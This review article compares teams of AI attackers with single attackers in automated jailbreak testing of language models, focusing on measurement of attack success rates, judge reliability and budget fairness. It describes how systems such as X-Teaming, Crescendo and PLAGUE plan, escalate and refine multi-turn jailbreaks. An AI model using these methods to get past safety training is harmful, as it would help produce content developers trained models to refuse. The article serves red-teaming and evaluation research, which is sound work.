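# Teams of AI attackers versus single attackers in adversarial testing of language models

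## What is an attacker team, and how is its success measured?

Adversarial testing means attacking an AI system, or the software around it, to find weaknesses before someone malicious does. In AI, this is usually called red teaming. Both a system's developers and outside researchers do it. The target can be a bare language model, an agent built on one, or an ordinary computer system.

At first, people did most adversarial testing by hand. Inventing good attacks takes time and creativity and exposes people to a lot of toxic text, which is why Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) argued for automating it in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI added, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, that automated attacks can find rare failures and supply hard examples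 for training. For these reasons, a language model now often plays the attacker.

Attackers work in two different settings. In one, the attacker only talks, trying to find a jailbreak, which is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In the other, the attacker uses tools such as a command line or a browser to break into software. This is called penetration testing when it is authorised. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides penetration testing into stages that run from reconnaissance through exploitation to exfiltration (copying data out). Researchers often test hacking agents on capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises that the attacker solves by recovering a hidden string. These are easy to score because the attacker either recovers the string or doesn't. Jailbreaks are harder to score because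 a person or an automated judge has to decide whether a reply was harmful, and this causes much of the difficulty in measuring success.

### The basic loop

Most automated attackers propose an attack, observe what the target does, and revise. The standard early example is Chao and colleagues' PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). An attacker model writes a candidate prompt, the target answers it with no memory of earlier candidates, and a judge scores the exchange. If the attempt fails, the prompt, reply and score go into the attacker's conversation history, and the attacker tries again. The main experiments ran 30 of these streams in parallel for at most three steps each, so a test case could take up to 90 queries to the target. PAIR broke Vicuna-13B, an open model, on 88% of 100 harmful requests and Llama-2 on 4%. Most successes came on the first or second query of a stream, which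 suggested that starting afresh might help more than refining a prompt for many steps.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP, which turns the chain into a tree. At each step the attacker writes several variations, an evaluator model discards any that are off topic, the target answers the rest, and the ten best-scoring attempts go on to the next round. PAIR is the special case with one variation and no discarding. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of 50 requests, with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, the success rate fell to 48%, even though the experimenters repeated that version up to 40 times per request to make up for its fewer queries. Without the off-topic filter, the success rate was 72% and the average rose to 55.4 queries.

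Crescendo, described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), attacks a model through a conversation instead of a single prompt. It starts with a harmless question and escalates gradually, building on the target's own replies. In the automated version, GPT-4 writes the questions and fills three judging roles: scoring each reply, checking the scorer's reasoning, and detecting refusals. After a refusal, the tool steps back a turn. The models in these early experiments are long out of date, but *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, still runs Crescendo through PyRIT, Microsoft's open toolkit for this kind of testing.

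### When does an attacker become a team?

A single attacker is one model instance that plans, acts and reads the results within one context, which is the text available to the model as it writes. An attacker team is two or more model instances with separate contexts that work on the same attack, in different roles or in parallel. The instances can all run the same underlying model, but their contexts are separate because none receives another's text unless the system passes it on. A common role is the planner, which chooses the strategy or the order of steps. X-Teaming, a jailbreak system, uses different agents to plan, carry out and optimise the attack.

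Published labels are looser than this definition. Shahriar and colleagues reserve "multi-agent" for cooperating agents with distinct roles, which would exclude identical agents that share their findings. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) uses "agentic system" for one that coordinates several roles "and/or tools" with memory over repeated model calls, so a lone attacker with a tool and memory would qualify.

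It is useful to call an attacker and a second instance a team only if the second instance helps decide what to try, for example by writing advice or choosing the next strategy. By this definition, PAIR is a single attacker, because its attacker plans, writes and reads the replies in one context, and its separate judge only returns a score. PAIR does, strictly, have two instances in two roles, but counting it as a team would make nearly every automated attack since 2023 a team attack and leave almost nothing to compare teams with. TAP is a borderline case, because its evaluator discards candidate prompts before the target sees them but writes none of its own.

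Ten identical copies of an attacker running in parallel count as a team only if they exchange information. Without that exchange, they are a single attacker making ten attempts on one target, and running them one after another would change only the waiting time. PAIR's 30 streams are arranged this way. Copies that read and write a shared memory, so that one copy's failure changes what another tries, are a team even if their instructions are identical.

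A system designed as a team acts as a single attacker in any run where its second agent is never called. This happens by design in what Shahriar and colleagues call hybrid systems, which typically send simple tasks to one agent and escalate only complex ones to several. On a set of easy tasks, such a system could get an excellent "team" result without any teamwork. Checking for this requires the run logs, because the architecture diagram shows only which agents could be called.

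This section is about who does the attacking. Other research covers attacks *on* systems made of several agents, for instance by someone who can insert messages into the channel the agents use to communicate. Both topics are called "multi-agent security", but the number of attackers and the number of agents in the target can vary independently. For example, a team of twenty attackers can target a single chatbot.

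### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the final scorer counts at least one success within the budget. The final scorer is whatever decides, after the attack, whether it worked: a person, a classifier, a language model, or a check for the hidden string. The budget is what the attacker may spend on a test case, in queries, turns, retries, tokens, time or money. With $n$ test cases,

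$$\mathrm{ASR}(B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{j \le m_i(B)} J(r_{ij}, x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the goal of test case $i$, $r_{ij}$ is the outcome of attempt $j$ at it, $m_i(B)$ is the number of attempts that budget $B$ allows, and $J$ is the final scorer, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are four test cases with three attempts each. Two attempts succeed on one case, one succeeds on another, and none succeed on the other two. The attack success rate (ASR) is 2/4, or 50%, although only 3 of the 12 attempts worked. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the name is a little misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed rather than the share of test cases. Papers also differ in which of the two they report. Crescendo's headline result against GPT-4 is 56.2% when averaged over ten runs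 per task, and 98% if one success in ten is enough.

The unit of the budget matters as much as its size, particularly for teams. A team that makes five internal model calls before each message to the target looks more efficient when the budget is measured in queries to the target than when it is measured in total tokens.

The choice of scorer $J$ also affects ASR. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found only five that had developed their own definition of harm. They then applied eight common scorers to identical outputs from one attack on two models, with 520 replies per model. ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the scorer. Llama-2 appeared more vulnerable under one scorer and Llama-3 under another, while a human annotator saw little difference (4.2% against 5.0%). The cutoff for success also changed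 the result. On the same five-point judgments, ASR was 4.6% when a score of 3 was enough and 1.3% when only the maximum counted. All eight scorers ranked a second, much stronger attack ahead by at least 58 points. A team's five-point lead over a single attacker is therefore more likely to depend on the choice of scorer than a fifty-point lead.

### Why the in-loop judge should not keep the score

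An in-loop judge is a model that scores the target's replies during an attack, and its scores guide the attacker's next move. Some papers call it a verifier, validator or controller. The final scorer is used only after the attack ends. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses different symbols for the two because an attack with an in-loop judge stops whenever that judge accepts a reply. Language-model judges vary from run to run, even at settings meant to make them repeatable. With enough tries, an attacker will therefore get some replies accepted by mistake. If the same judge also decides the final result, those mistakes count as successes. *SEMA-Auto* removes the in-loop judge by training the attacker to decide when to stop.

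Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, both to steer PAIR's attack and to count its successes. They picked it because it wrongly counted only 7% of harmless exchanges as jailbreaks in a sample of 100, although it missed 47% of real jailbreaks. If each of 90 replies had an independent 7% chance of being wrongly accepted, PAIR would appear to succeed on practically every test case against any target. It actually scored 0% against Claude 2, so false acceptances must be concentrated in particular kinds of reply, which evidently don't include plain refusals. This limits the risk of inflated scores, but an attacker that reads the judge's scores could easily drift towards the kinds of reply the judge gets wrong.

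The error a judge introduces into the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the true rate as well as on how often the judge is wrong. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), the same judge guides the attacker and decides final success. Checked against 279 conversations that two doctoral students had labelled, it had a false positive rate of about 12% and a false negative rate of about 15%, from which the paper derives an error of roughly 2.5 points in ASR. When each case gets one attempt, a formula from Chouldechova and colleagues gives an expected measured ASR of $0.85a + 0.12(1-a)$ for this judge, where $a$ is the true rate. The error stays within 2.5 points only when $a$ is between about 35% and 54%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel there. For a robust target with a true rate of 10%, the measured ASR would be about 19%.

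Only one of these works directly tested the effect of separating the two roles. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled many replies per request from Llama 2 and picked the best one using either the final judge itself or a separate scoring model. Using the separate model lowered ASR only a little. But in the setup they were replicating, the two models had the same kind of training on data from the same source, so they probably shared many of their mistakes. An independent scorer might have lowered ASR more.

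Some benchmarks separate the judge used during an attack from the one that scores the result. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used set of harmful requests, supplies one classifier for use during attacks and another, built on a different base model, for final scoring. They agree with human labels 88.6% and 93.2% of the time, respectively. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), the judge used during the attack does not count toward the result. Two independent scorers grade the final replies, and methods are compared at equal budgets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 queries. Mixing the two roles is still common, and there is still confusion about which methods do it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of unreliable judges, lists PAIR among the attacks that work without judge feedback, although PAIR's algorithm passes the judge's score back to the attacker at every step.

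### Three changes at once

Suppose the scoring is sound, and a team with a planner and two attackers reaches an 80% success rate where a single attacker reached 60%. The improvement may not come from teamwork, because moving from one attacker to a team usually changes three things at once.

The team adds a planner, which works out a strategy before any message is sent. The team's members also have separate contexts, so an attacker may start without a long record of refusals. The number of attempts has probably gone up too, because a planner that produces five strategies tends to get all five tried. Any one of these changes could account for the 20 points.

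Published systems rarely make it possible to tell whether a team outperforms a single attacker. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, complain that multi-turn jailbreaks are released as complete pipelines, each with its own budget, judge, retry rule and way of generating strategies, so a better score may reflect a better attack or just different conditions. Sometimes there is no comparison at all. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, present an architecture of attackers, target and jury, but say they ran no single-model baseline and describe the case for separate roles as "a design rationale".

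A team's advantage could come from more attempts, separate contexts or different roles, and each possibility needs its own control. The control for attempts is to restart the single attacker until it has used the same total resources as the team. The control for separation is to have one model alternate between planner and attacker within one context, which keeps the roles but removes the separation. The control for roles is to give every team member the same instructions while keeping the separate contexts and shared memory. Without these controls, comparing success rates of 80% and 60% cannot show whether the difference comes from a good division of labour or from more attempts.

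## How do jailbreak teams divide the work?

Most jailbreak teams have one role that works out a strategy, another that talks to the target, and a third that scores the replies. Some add a fourth that revises failed messages. X-Teaming (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has all four roles, and its pseudocode is detailed enough to follow one request from start to finish.

### One request through X-Teaming

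The planner, GPT-4o, receives a harmful request from HarmBench and writes 50 plans for it in five batches of ten. It sees earlier plans while writing later ones so that it doesn't repeat itself. Each plan sets out who the attacker will pretend to be, in what setting, and how the conversation should move step by step from a neutral topic to the request. The system then uses ten of the 50 plans, picked at random, so the planner adds variety without judging which plans are the most promising.

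The attacker is a smaller open model, Qwen-2.5-32B, which starts a new conversation with the target for each plan. On every turn it receives the current step of the plan, the conversation so far and the scores of earlier replies, and it writes one message. After the target answers, X-Teaming's in-loop judge, the verifier (GPT-4o again), scores the answer from 1 (a refusal or something irrelevant) to 5 (full compliance) and gives a written reason.

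If the score is at least as high as on the previous step, the attacker moves on to the next step of the plan. If the score has dropped, the system calls the prompt optimiser, which is Qwen-2.5-32B running TextGrad, a method that improves a text through written criticism. The optimiser rewrites the failed message using the history and the verifier's reason, and the new message goes to the target. Each step gets at most four retries, after which the attack moves on regardless and keeps the best-scoring attempt in its history. Each retry uses one of the conversation's seven turns, so a single step can take up five of them.

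When the attacker finishes its plan with turns left and no score of 5, the planner receives the conversation and the verifier's feedback and adds more steps, keeping the same persona and setting. The conversation stops at a score of 5 or after seven turns, and the system moves to the next plan. With ten plans of seven turns each, the attacker can send the target up to 70 messages for a single request.

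X-Teaming's ten conversations share no information, so a failed plan doesn't inform the next one. In this respect they resemble PAIR's parallel streams. X-Teaming's agents work together only within each conversation.

The optimiser does seem to matter there. In attacks with ten plans and seven turns, Rahman and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 70.7% without it and 92.7% when it could retry once. Two retries gave 97.6%, and three or four gave 90.2%. These percentages fit a test set of 41 requests, so the final drop amounts to three requests and may be noise. The rise from 70.7% to 92.7% is harder to dismiss, because retries counted towards the seven turns and so gave the attack no extra messages to the target. They did require extra internal model calls, though, and nobody tested whether the attacker could have criticised and rewritten its own messages equally well.

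### X-Teaming's results and its baselines

On HarmBench, Rahman and colleagues report the following attack success rates (ASR, in %):

| Target | PAIR | Crescendo | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.0 | 46.0 | 84.5 | 94.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 50.0 | 66.5 | 67.9 (larger settings) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | – | 42.1 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | – | 68.6 | 98.1 |
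| Llama-3-8B | 18.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 36.0 | 62.0 | 85.5 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3-8B with extra safety training | – | 12.0 | 21.4 | 91.8 |

Developers have since replaced all of these targets with several generations of newer models, so the table is useful for comparing attacks with each other but is weak evidence of how well X-Teaming would work today.

*Derail Yourself* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced ActorAttack, the strongest baseline, which uses a single attacker. One model plans a conversation, drafts all its questions in advance by guessing what the target will answer, and revises them if the target refuses or doesn't know the topic. Even without revisions, its attack success rate on GPT-4o was 80.5%, so planning ahead doesn't require a separate planner.

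X-Teaming had a much larger message budget than ActorAttack. Its table repeats the ActorAttack figures that Ren and colleagues had published for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two ordinary Llama models. In those experiments, ActorAttack got three conversations per request, each with at most five queries. That allowed 15 messages per request, compared with 70 for X-Teaming. The gap was wider on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where X-Teaming used a larger configuration with all 50 plans and ten turns each. It could send up to 500 messages per request, and its success rate of 67.9% was 1.4 points higher than ActorAttack's. The 96.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in X-Teaming's abstract also comes from this configuration.

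It is hard to tell from the table alone how much the extra attempts helped. *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-turn jailbreaks, found that ActorAttack's success rate rose and then levelled off as it was given more paths to the same goal. The review attributes the increase mainly to a better chance that one of the paths would work. Extra attempts could explain some of X-Teaming's lead in the same way.

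The largest lead in the table, 70 points, is on the Llama model with extra safety training. That training used SafeMTData, a dataset that Ren and colleagues had generated with ActorAttack, so the model had in effect been trained against one of the two attacks. X-Teaming had another advantage, because Rahman and colleagues chose its settings by testing on this same model, though with a separate set of requests. The result shows that training against one multi-turn attack may not protect a model from another, but it isn't good evidence that four agents are better than one.

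GPT-4o planned the attacks, judged responses during them, and was the main scorer of the final results. In one row of the results, it was also the target. Rahman and colleagues checked its verdicts against those of HarmBench's own classifier, which matched 84.5% of the time on average. Llama Guard 3's verdicts matched 69.1% of the time.

Even with 84.5% agreement, the judge's ASR can be far off when nearly every attack counts as a success. If that average held for attacks on GPT-4o, the judge and the classifier would disagree on 15.5% of them. The judge rejected only 5.7%, so most of the disagreements must be attacks that the judge accepted and the classifier rejected. The classifier's ASR would then be between 79% and 90%, compared with the judge's 94.3%.

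ActorAttack also used GPT-4o as its judge, which makes the comparison fairer. But X-Teaming's judge scores every reply, up to 70 per request, and a single score of 5 counts as a success. In ActorAttack's pseudocode, the judge decides success based only on the last reply in each of three conversations. Replies wrongly judged successful are therefore more likely to inflate X-Teaming's figures.

Rahman and colleagues compare X-Teaming only with other published methods, none of which is a single agent with the same resources. Their results show that X-Teaming is a strong attack, but not that it needs more than one agent.

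### Teams with a memory

X-Teaming starts from scratch on every request. *PLAGUE* (2025) describes a system that reuses successful strategies on later requests and divides the conversation into phases.

PLAGUE's attacker model, DeepSeek-R1, first looks up strategies that worked on similar requests and uses them as examples to write a short plan, normally of two steps. In the "primer" phase, it carries out every step except the last to build context. In the "finisher" phase, it keeps that context fixed and makes the request itself, trying again until it succeeds or runs out of budget. Throughout, a scoring model scores each reply out of ten and writes a critique for the attacker. If the score is too low, the system deletes the turn from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's, which is called backtracking. When an attack succeeds, the system saves its strategy to memory.

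PLAGUE is a less obvious team than X-Teaming because the same model plans and attacks. It still qualifies because a second instance uses critiques to advise the attacker on what to try.

Of the systems discussed here, PLAGUE comes closest to a comparison with a single attacker on equal terms. Every method could call the target at most six times. One experiment began with GOAT, a single attacker that chooses from a fixed list of strategies, and added PLAGUE's components one by one. With a yes-or-no judge, the success rates (ASR, in %) were:

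| Configuration | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT alone | 44.5 | 14.2 |
| + backtracking | 47.0 | 24.8 |
| + the scorer's critiques | 59.0 | 25.7 |
| + planner | 58.2 | 31.0 |
| + memory of successful strategies | 66.2 | 31.8 |

On o3, nearly all of the improvement came from the critiques and the memory, and the planner added nothing. On Opus 4.1, backtracking helped most and the planner also helped, but the critiques and the memory barely did. The order in which the components were added could affect these numbers, since a planner might look more useful if it were added before the critiques. Still, the value of a role clearly depends on the target. Backtracking is a rule rather than a role, and a single attacker can follow it, as Crescendo does.

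The cap on calls to the target also doesn't make the total resources equal. On o3, PLAGUE averaged 6.5 model calls per attack and GOAT averaged 3.1, not counting the scoring of each turn. GOAT might have closed part of the gap if it had been allowed to make as many calls and use the extra ones for new attempts.

A second experiment on Opus 4.1 is the best evidence from any of these systems that the added structure helps. PLAGUE's initial 31.8% was below the 35.2% that Crescendo reached alone. When the experimenters used Crescendo as the finisher inside PLAGUE, the rate rose to 46.7%, which is 11.5 points above plain Crescendo with almost the same average number of calls (6.0 against 5.8). This evidence has two weaknesses. The experimenters turned to Crescendo after the first version had done badly on this target, so they had in a sense tuned the attack to it. The gain also came from a bundle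 of components, some of which a single attacker could use.

PLAGUE's headline figure, 81.4% on o3, is an average of StrongREJECT scores, which grade each reply from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it is. The share of requests on which the attack was judged to work is 66.2%, as shown in the table. The model that steers the attack also does the grading for both figures, using a different prompt. *PLAGUE* also reports much lower scores for X-Teaming than for PLAGUE when both have a similar budget.

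A team's memory can also hold attacks drawn from published research. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2025) pairs an agent that tests the target with one that reads new research. The second agent, called the strategy proposer, searches an academic database for recent papers on jailbreaking and rates them for novelty and reported performance. It then proposes attacks based on the highest-rated papers, sometimes combining ideas from several. It writes each attack as code, tries it on a small part of HarmBench, and revises it if it succeeds less than 30% of the time. Attacks that pass are added to a library.

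The testing agent works from that library. For each request, it chooses an attack or a combination of attacks using a record of how often each has worked and the resources it used. It can also start from a broad category such as hate speech and write its own test cases. The two agents work one after the other and share the library as memory, but they don't exchange messages.

In the main experiment, the library began with four human-designed attacks, including PAIR, and the proposer added eight. On 240 HarmBench requests, AutoRedTeamer had an 82% success rate against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 60% each for PAIR and TAP. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its rate was 28%. No other automated method exceeded 5% on that model, although a fixed prompt by a human expert reached 14%. Against GPT-4o, AutoRedTeamer reached 69%, less than the 76% for AutoDAN-Turbo, an earlier system that builds its own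 collection of strategies.

The systems used very different numbers of model calls. AutoRedTeamer used 14 per request on Llama-3.1-70B, after 82 to build the library. PAIR used 26 and TAP 762, while AutoDAN-Turbo used 8 after about 60,000 in preparation. AutoRedTeamer therefore needed few calls for what it achieved, but this compares whole systems with different budgets. Zhou, Wu and colleagues did not test one agent with the resources that the two agents had.

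In a more informative test, the testing agent had only the four original, human-designed attacks and none of the proposer's, and it reached 75% on Llama-3.1-70B. AutoRedTeamer's full system beats PAIR by 22 points, so 15 of those points came from having several attacks to choose from and a method for choosing. The proposer accounts for the other seven, or for 11 if the full system's rate is the 86% given in the paper's text rather than the 82% in its tables. With only the proposer's attacks, the rate was 78%, slightly better than with the human-designed set.

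The proposer adds seven points, a modest gain for a whole agent, but this test can't measure its value over time. A fixed library becomes less effective as developers patch known weaknesses, and an agent that keeps reading could keep the library current. Testing that would require running the system for many months against updated targets. Researchers could also check whether one agent can do the reading and then the testing, since the two jobs never overlap.

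### Attacks that combine text and images

*JPRO* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of four for attacking models that accept images as well as text. The planner picks from a library of tactics and writes five "directions" for each request. The attacker, GPT-4.1, turns a direction into a written message and an image description, and an image generator produces the image from that description.

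Only JPRO has a modifier, which compares the generated picture with the plan and has an editing model correct any differences. Image generators often leave out or distort part of the description, and an attack that depends on the picture then fails for reasons unrelated to the target's defences. Without the modifier, attacks took more turns and succeeded less often, and the messages gradually drifted from the plan. This is a good reason to check the picture in a separate step, since checking a picture is a different task from writing a message, but it is less clear whether the check needs its own context.

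A verifier then scores the target's reply for harmfulness and for relevance to the request, and suggests what to change. If either score falls, the attempt at that direction starts over; otherwise, the conversation continues. The attack succeeds if a reply gets full marks on both within seven turns.

JPRO beat every baseline on all six target models. On HarmBench requests, its success rate was 65.5% against GPT-4o and 67.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 49.5% and 61.0% for IDEATOR, an earlier automated attack and the strongest baseline overall. On RedTeam-2K, a set of 2,000 harmful questions, JPRO succeeded against GPT-4o 60.95% of the time and IDEATOR 51.35%. GPT-4o again both judged attempts during the attack and scored the final results.

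Zhou, Bai and colleagues take JPRO's lead over IDEATOR as a sign of how important interaction between agents is. They gave every baseline GPT-4.1 as a helper, so a stronger attacking model doesn't explain the lead. But they ran the baselines in their official forms, which differ in how many attempts they make. MIRAGE, for example, uses a three-turn conversation, while JPRO can run five directions for seven turns each. They did not test a single agent with as many attempts as JPRO.

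Their own further tests on GPT-4o suggest that the number of attempts matters a great deal. With one direction, the full team succeeded on 6.5% of the RedTeam-2K questions when given one turn and 22.5% when given seven, still less than half of IDEATOR's rate. It reached 60.95% only with five directions. Five independent tries with a 22.5% chance each would succeed at least once 72% of the time, so repetition alone could produce a jump this large, even if the planner's five directions were no better than five restarts.

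The verifier's advice looks more like a benefit of teamwork. When the experimenters withheld it but kept the directions and turns the same, the attack success rate fell from 61.7% to 50.35%, about level with IDEATOR. PLAGUE's critiques had a similar effect against o3. In both cases the attacker did better when another model critiqued its last attempt, although neither experiment included an attacker that reviewed its own work.

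Zhang and colleagues designed MT-JailBench to give every attack the same number of turns, retries and strategies, and the same judge, so that differences in results would reflect the quality of the attack rather than the number of tries.

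## Do jailbreak teams still win when budget and judge are the same?

An attacker that gets more tries will break more test cases, even if none of the tries is any better than before. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.2$, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 89%. An attack that usually fails can therefore have a high success rate just because it is tried more times.

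This calculation treats all test cases as equally hard, which they rarely are. Suppose instead that $p$ is 0.4 for half the cases and 0 for the other half. The average single-attempt rate is still 20%, but ten attempts succeed on only about 50% of cases, because the attacker breaks nearly all of the vulnerable half and none of the rest. More attempts would add almost nothing. The average single-attempt rate is therefore not enough to correct a team's score for its extra attempts.

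Most sets of requests probably lie somewhere between these two examples. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The method fits the parameters to a few attempts per request and then extrapolates to $N$ attempts. Averaging the formula above over the distribution gives

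$$\mathrm{ASR}@N = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\ \beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 1$, the average single-attempt rate is again 20% and ten attempts again reach about 50%. But a hundred attempts reach 71%, because some requests are very hard and none is impossible. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a general version of this. The negative logarithm of the average success rate shrinks as a power of the number of attempts if and only if the distribution of single-attempt rates follows a matching power law near zero. In other words, the hardest cases determine how much an attacker gains from trying again and again.

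Repetition is a strong baseline in practice too. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent them to Llama-2-7B with no jailbreak, sampling 50 replies to each at a high temperature, which makes replies more random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, and most of the others below 60%. The judges were not identical, and many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful, so repetition would probably do worse on a stricter set. Still, a new attack that gets 50 tries should at least beat sending the unmodified request 50 times.

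X-Teaming succeeded more often when it had more attempts. With seven turns per conversation and the prompt optimiser switched off, Rahman and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 70.7% with 10 plans and 97.6% with 40. On a test set of about 41 requests, those rates correspond to 29 and 40 successes. Increasing the number of plans to 50 brought no further improvement.

If all 41 requests were equally vulnerable, a 70.7% success rate in ten tries would imply about 11.6% per plan, and 40 tries would then reach 99%. So repetition alone could explain the rise. Rahman and colleagues attribute it to the variety of the plans, and they may be partly right. Repeating one plan might never work on some requests, as in the example where half the cases had $p = 0$, and a planner could help by finding approaches that work on them. Running a single plan 40 times could have separated the two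 explanations.

Using the optimiser also improved the attack. When it was allowed two retries, ten plans did as well as 40 without it.

### Five attacks under the same limits

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt five multi-turn attacks in MT-JailBench and ran them on 159 HarmBench requests. Only X-Teaming had separate roles for planning and revising. The others were Crescendo, ActorBreaker (a later version of ActorAttack), Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door. Chain of Attack prepares a sequence of questions and adjusts it according to how close the replies come to the harmful request. Foot-in-the-Door starts with a harmless question and moves towards the request in small steps. In every attack, Qwen-2.5-32B wrote and revised the messages, and GPT-4o was the judge.

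Each attack ran under two budgets. The "abundant" budget kept roughly the published settings and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The "limited" budget allowed 10 exchanges and no fresh start after a failed conversation, so X-Teaming had one plan instead of ten. Under both budgets, conversations had at most five turns, and a retry counted as an exchange but not as a turn.

These are the success rates (ASR, in %) under the abundant and then the limited budget, with each attack scored by its own judge:

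| Target | Crescendo | Chain of Attack | ActorBreaker | Foot-in-the-Door | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2 → 79.3 | 92.5 → 80.5 | 64.8 → 30.8 | 86.8 → 79.3 | 87.9 → 71.7 |
| GPT-5 | 24.1 → 24.8 | 81.1 → 45.9 | 35.2 → 15.1 | 71.1 → 65.4 | 56.6 → 31.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 72.3 → 73.0 | 97.5 → 84.3 | 59.8 → 23.9 | 92.5 → 92.5 | 89.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.0 → 57.9 | 83.7 → 62.9 | 52.2 → 25.2 | 93.1 → 88.7 | 76.6 → 45.3 |

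X-Teaming lost 16 to 31 points when its budget shrank. ActorBreaker, which can also abandon a conversation and start another, lost 20 to 36 points. Crescendo's score hardly changed.

Crescendo's stability doesn't necessarily mean that it uses a small budget well. Its abundant setting allowed more retries after a refusal but still only one conversation, while X-Teaming had up to ten, so the abundant results don't compare equal numbers of attempts. When Zhang and colleagues later let the message-writing parts of both attacks restart many times, the success rates were similar.

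Raising the budget from ten exchanges to 50 increased X-Teaming's success rate against GPT-5 from 31.8% to 56.6%. If every request had been equally vulnerable, five independent ten-exchange attempts would have succeeded on 85% of them, so some requests must have been much harder than others.

### The same results under three judges

The scores in the table come from judges of differing strictness. Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door each use their own yes-or-no judge, while Crescendo, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming use a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues rescored the results and counted a success only if all three judges agreed.

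With the abundant budget on GPT-4o, the success rate of Foot-in-the-Door fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, and that of Chain of Attack from 92.5% to 49.1%. X-Teaming fell from 87.9% to 72.6% and Crescendo from 74.2% to 64.8%. Part of the fall for Foot-in-the-Door and Chain of Attack may come from stopping too early, because an attack that ends as soon as a lenient judge accepts a reply makes no further attempt to get one that a stricter judge would accept. This doesn't affect the comparison between Crescendo and X-Teaming, since both used the same judge during the attack.

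Applying the limited budget and the three-judge rule together gives the fairest comparison in the study (ASR, in %):

| Target | Crescendo | Chain of Attack | ActorBreaker | Foot-in-the-Door | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 44.7 | 19.5 | 17.6 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5 | 18.3 | 11.3 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.5 | 40.3 | 17.6 | 28.9 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.9 | 34.6 | 18.9 | 22.6 | 39.0 |

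When all attacks have the same budget and judge, Crescendo ranks first on three targets and X-Teaming ranks first on GPT-5. With the abundant budget and each attack's own judge, Crescendo ranked fourth on three targets and last on GPT-5.

The order of these two attacks reversed mainly because the budget changed. On GPT-4o, X-Teaming led Crescendo by 13.7 points with the abundant budget, and it still led by 7.8 when all three judges had to agree. With the limited budget, it trailed by about 7.5 points under either scoring rule. The order also reversed on both Llama models. X-Teaming kept its lead on GPT-5, but the lead shrank from 32.5 points to 7.

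These differences are small: Crescendo's leads amount to between 7 and 12 requests out of 159, and X-Teaming's lead on GPT-5 to 11. If each run counts as a separate sample, no gap is larger than about 1.5 standard errors, so each could easily be due to chance. The three judges are all GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may share its mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that using the same judge for two attacks doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may make more mistakes on the replies that one of them produces. Their example compares two targets rather than two attacks. Both targets have a true success rate of 50%, but a judge that is right 80% of the time reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. An error of that size would exceed the gaps between Crescendo and X-Teaming.

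The comparison shows that X-Teaming's large advantage over Crescendo depended on having more attempts, but it doesn't establish that Crescendo is the better attack.

### How good a control is Crescendo?

Crescendo is MT-JailBench's closest equivalent to a single-attacker control for X-Teaming. One model writes each message after reading the conversation so far, and rewrites a message if the target refuses it. Crescendo has no planner or separate optimiser, but it uses the same underlying model, judge, and caps on turns and exchanges as X-Teaming.

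A proper control would also keep X-Teaming's instructions and rules but merge its roles into one context. Crescendo has its own instructions, including worked examples of how to write the messages, and its own rule for when to retry. If Crescendo wins, the reason could be the quality of its examples rather than its use of a single attacker.

MT-JailBench's limits may also suit Crescendo better than X-Teaming. X-Teaming's designers chose seven turns per conversation, but MT-JailBench allowed five. In Rahman and colleagues' tests with ten plans and no optimiser, X-Teaming's success rate rose from 19.5% with two turns to 92.7% with eight, so losing two turns could lower its success rate a lot.

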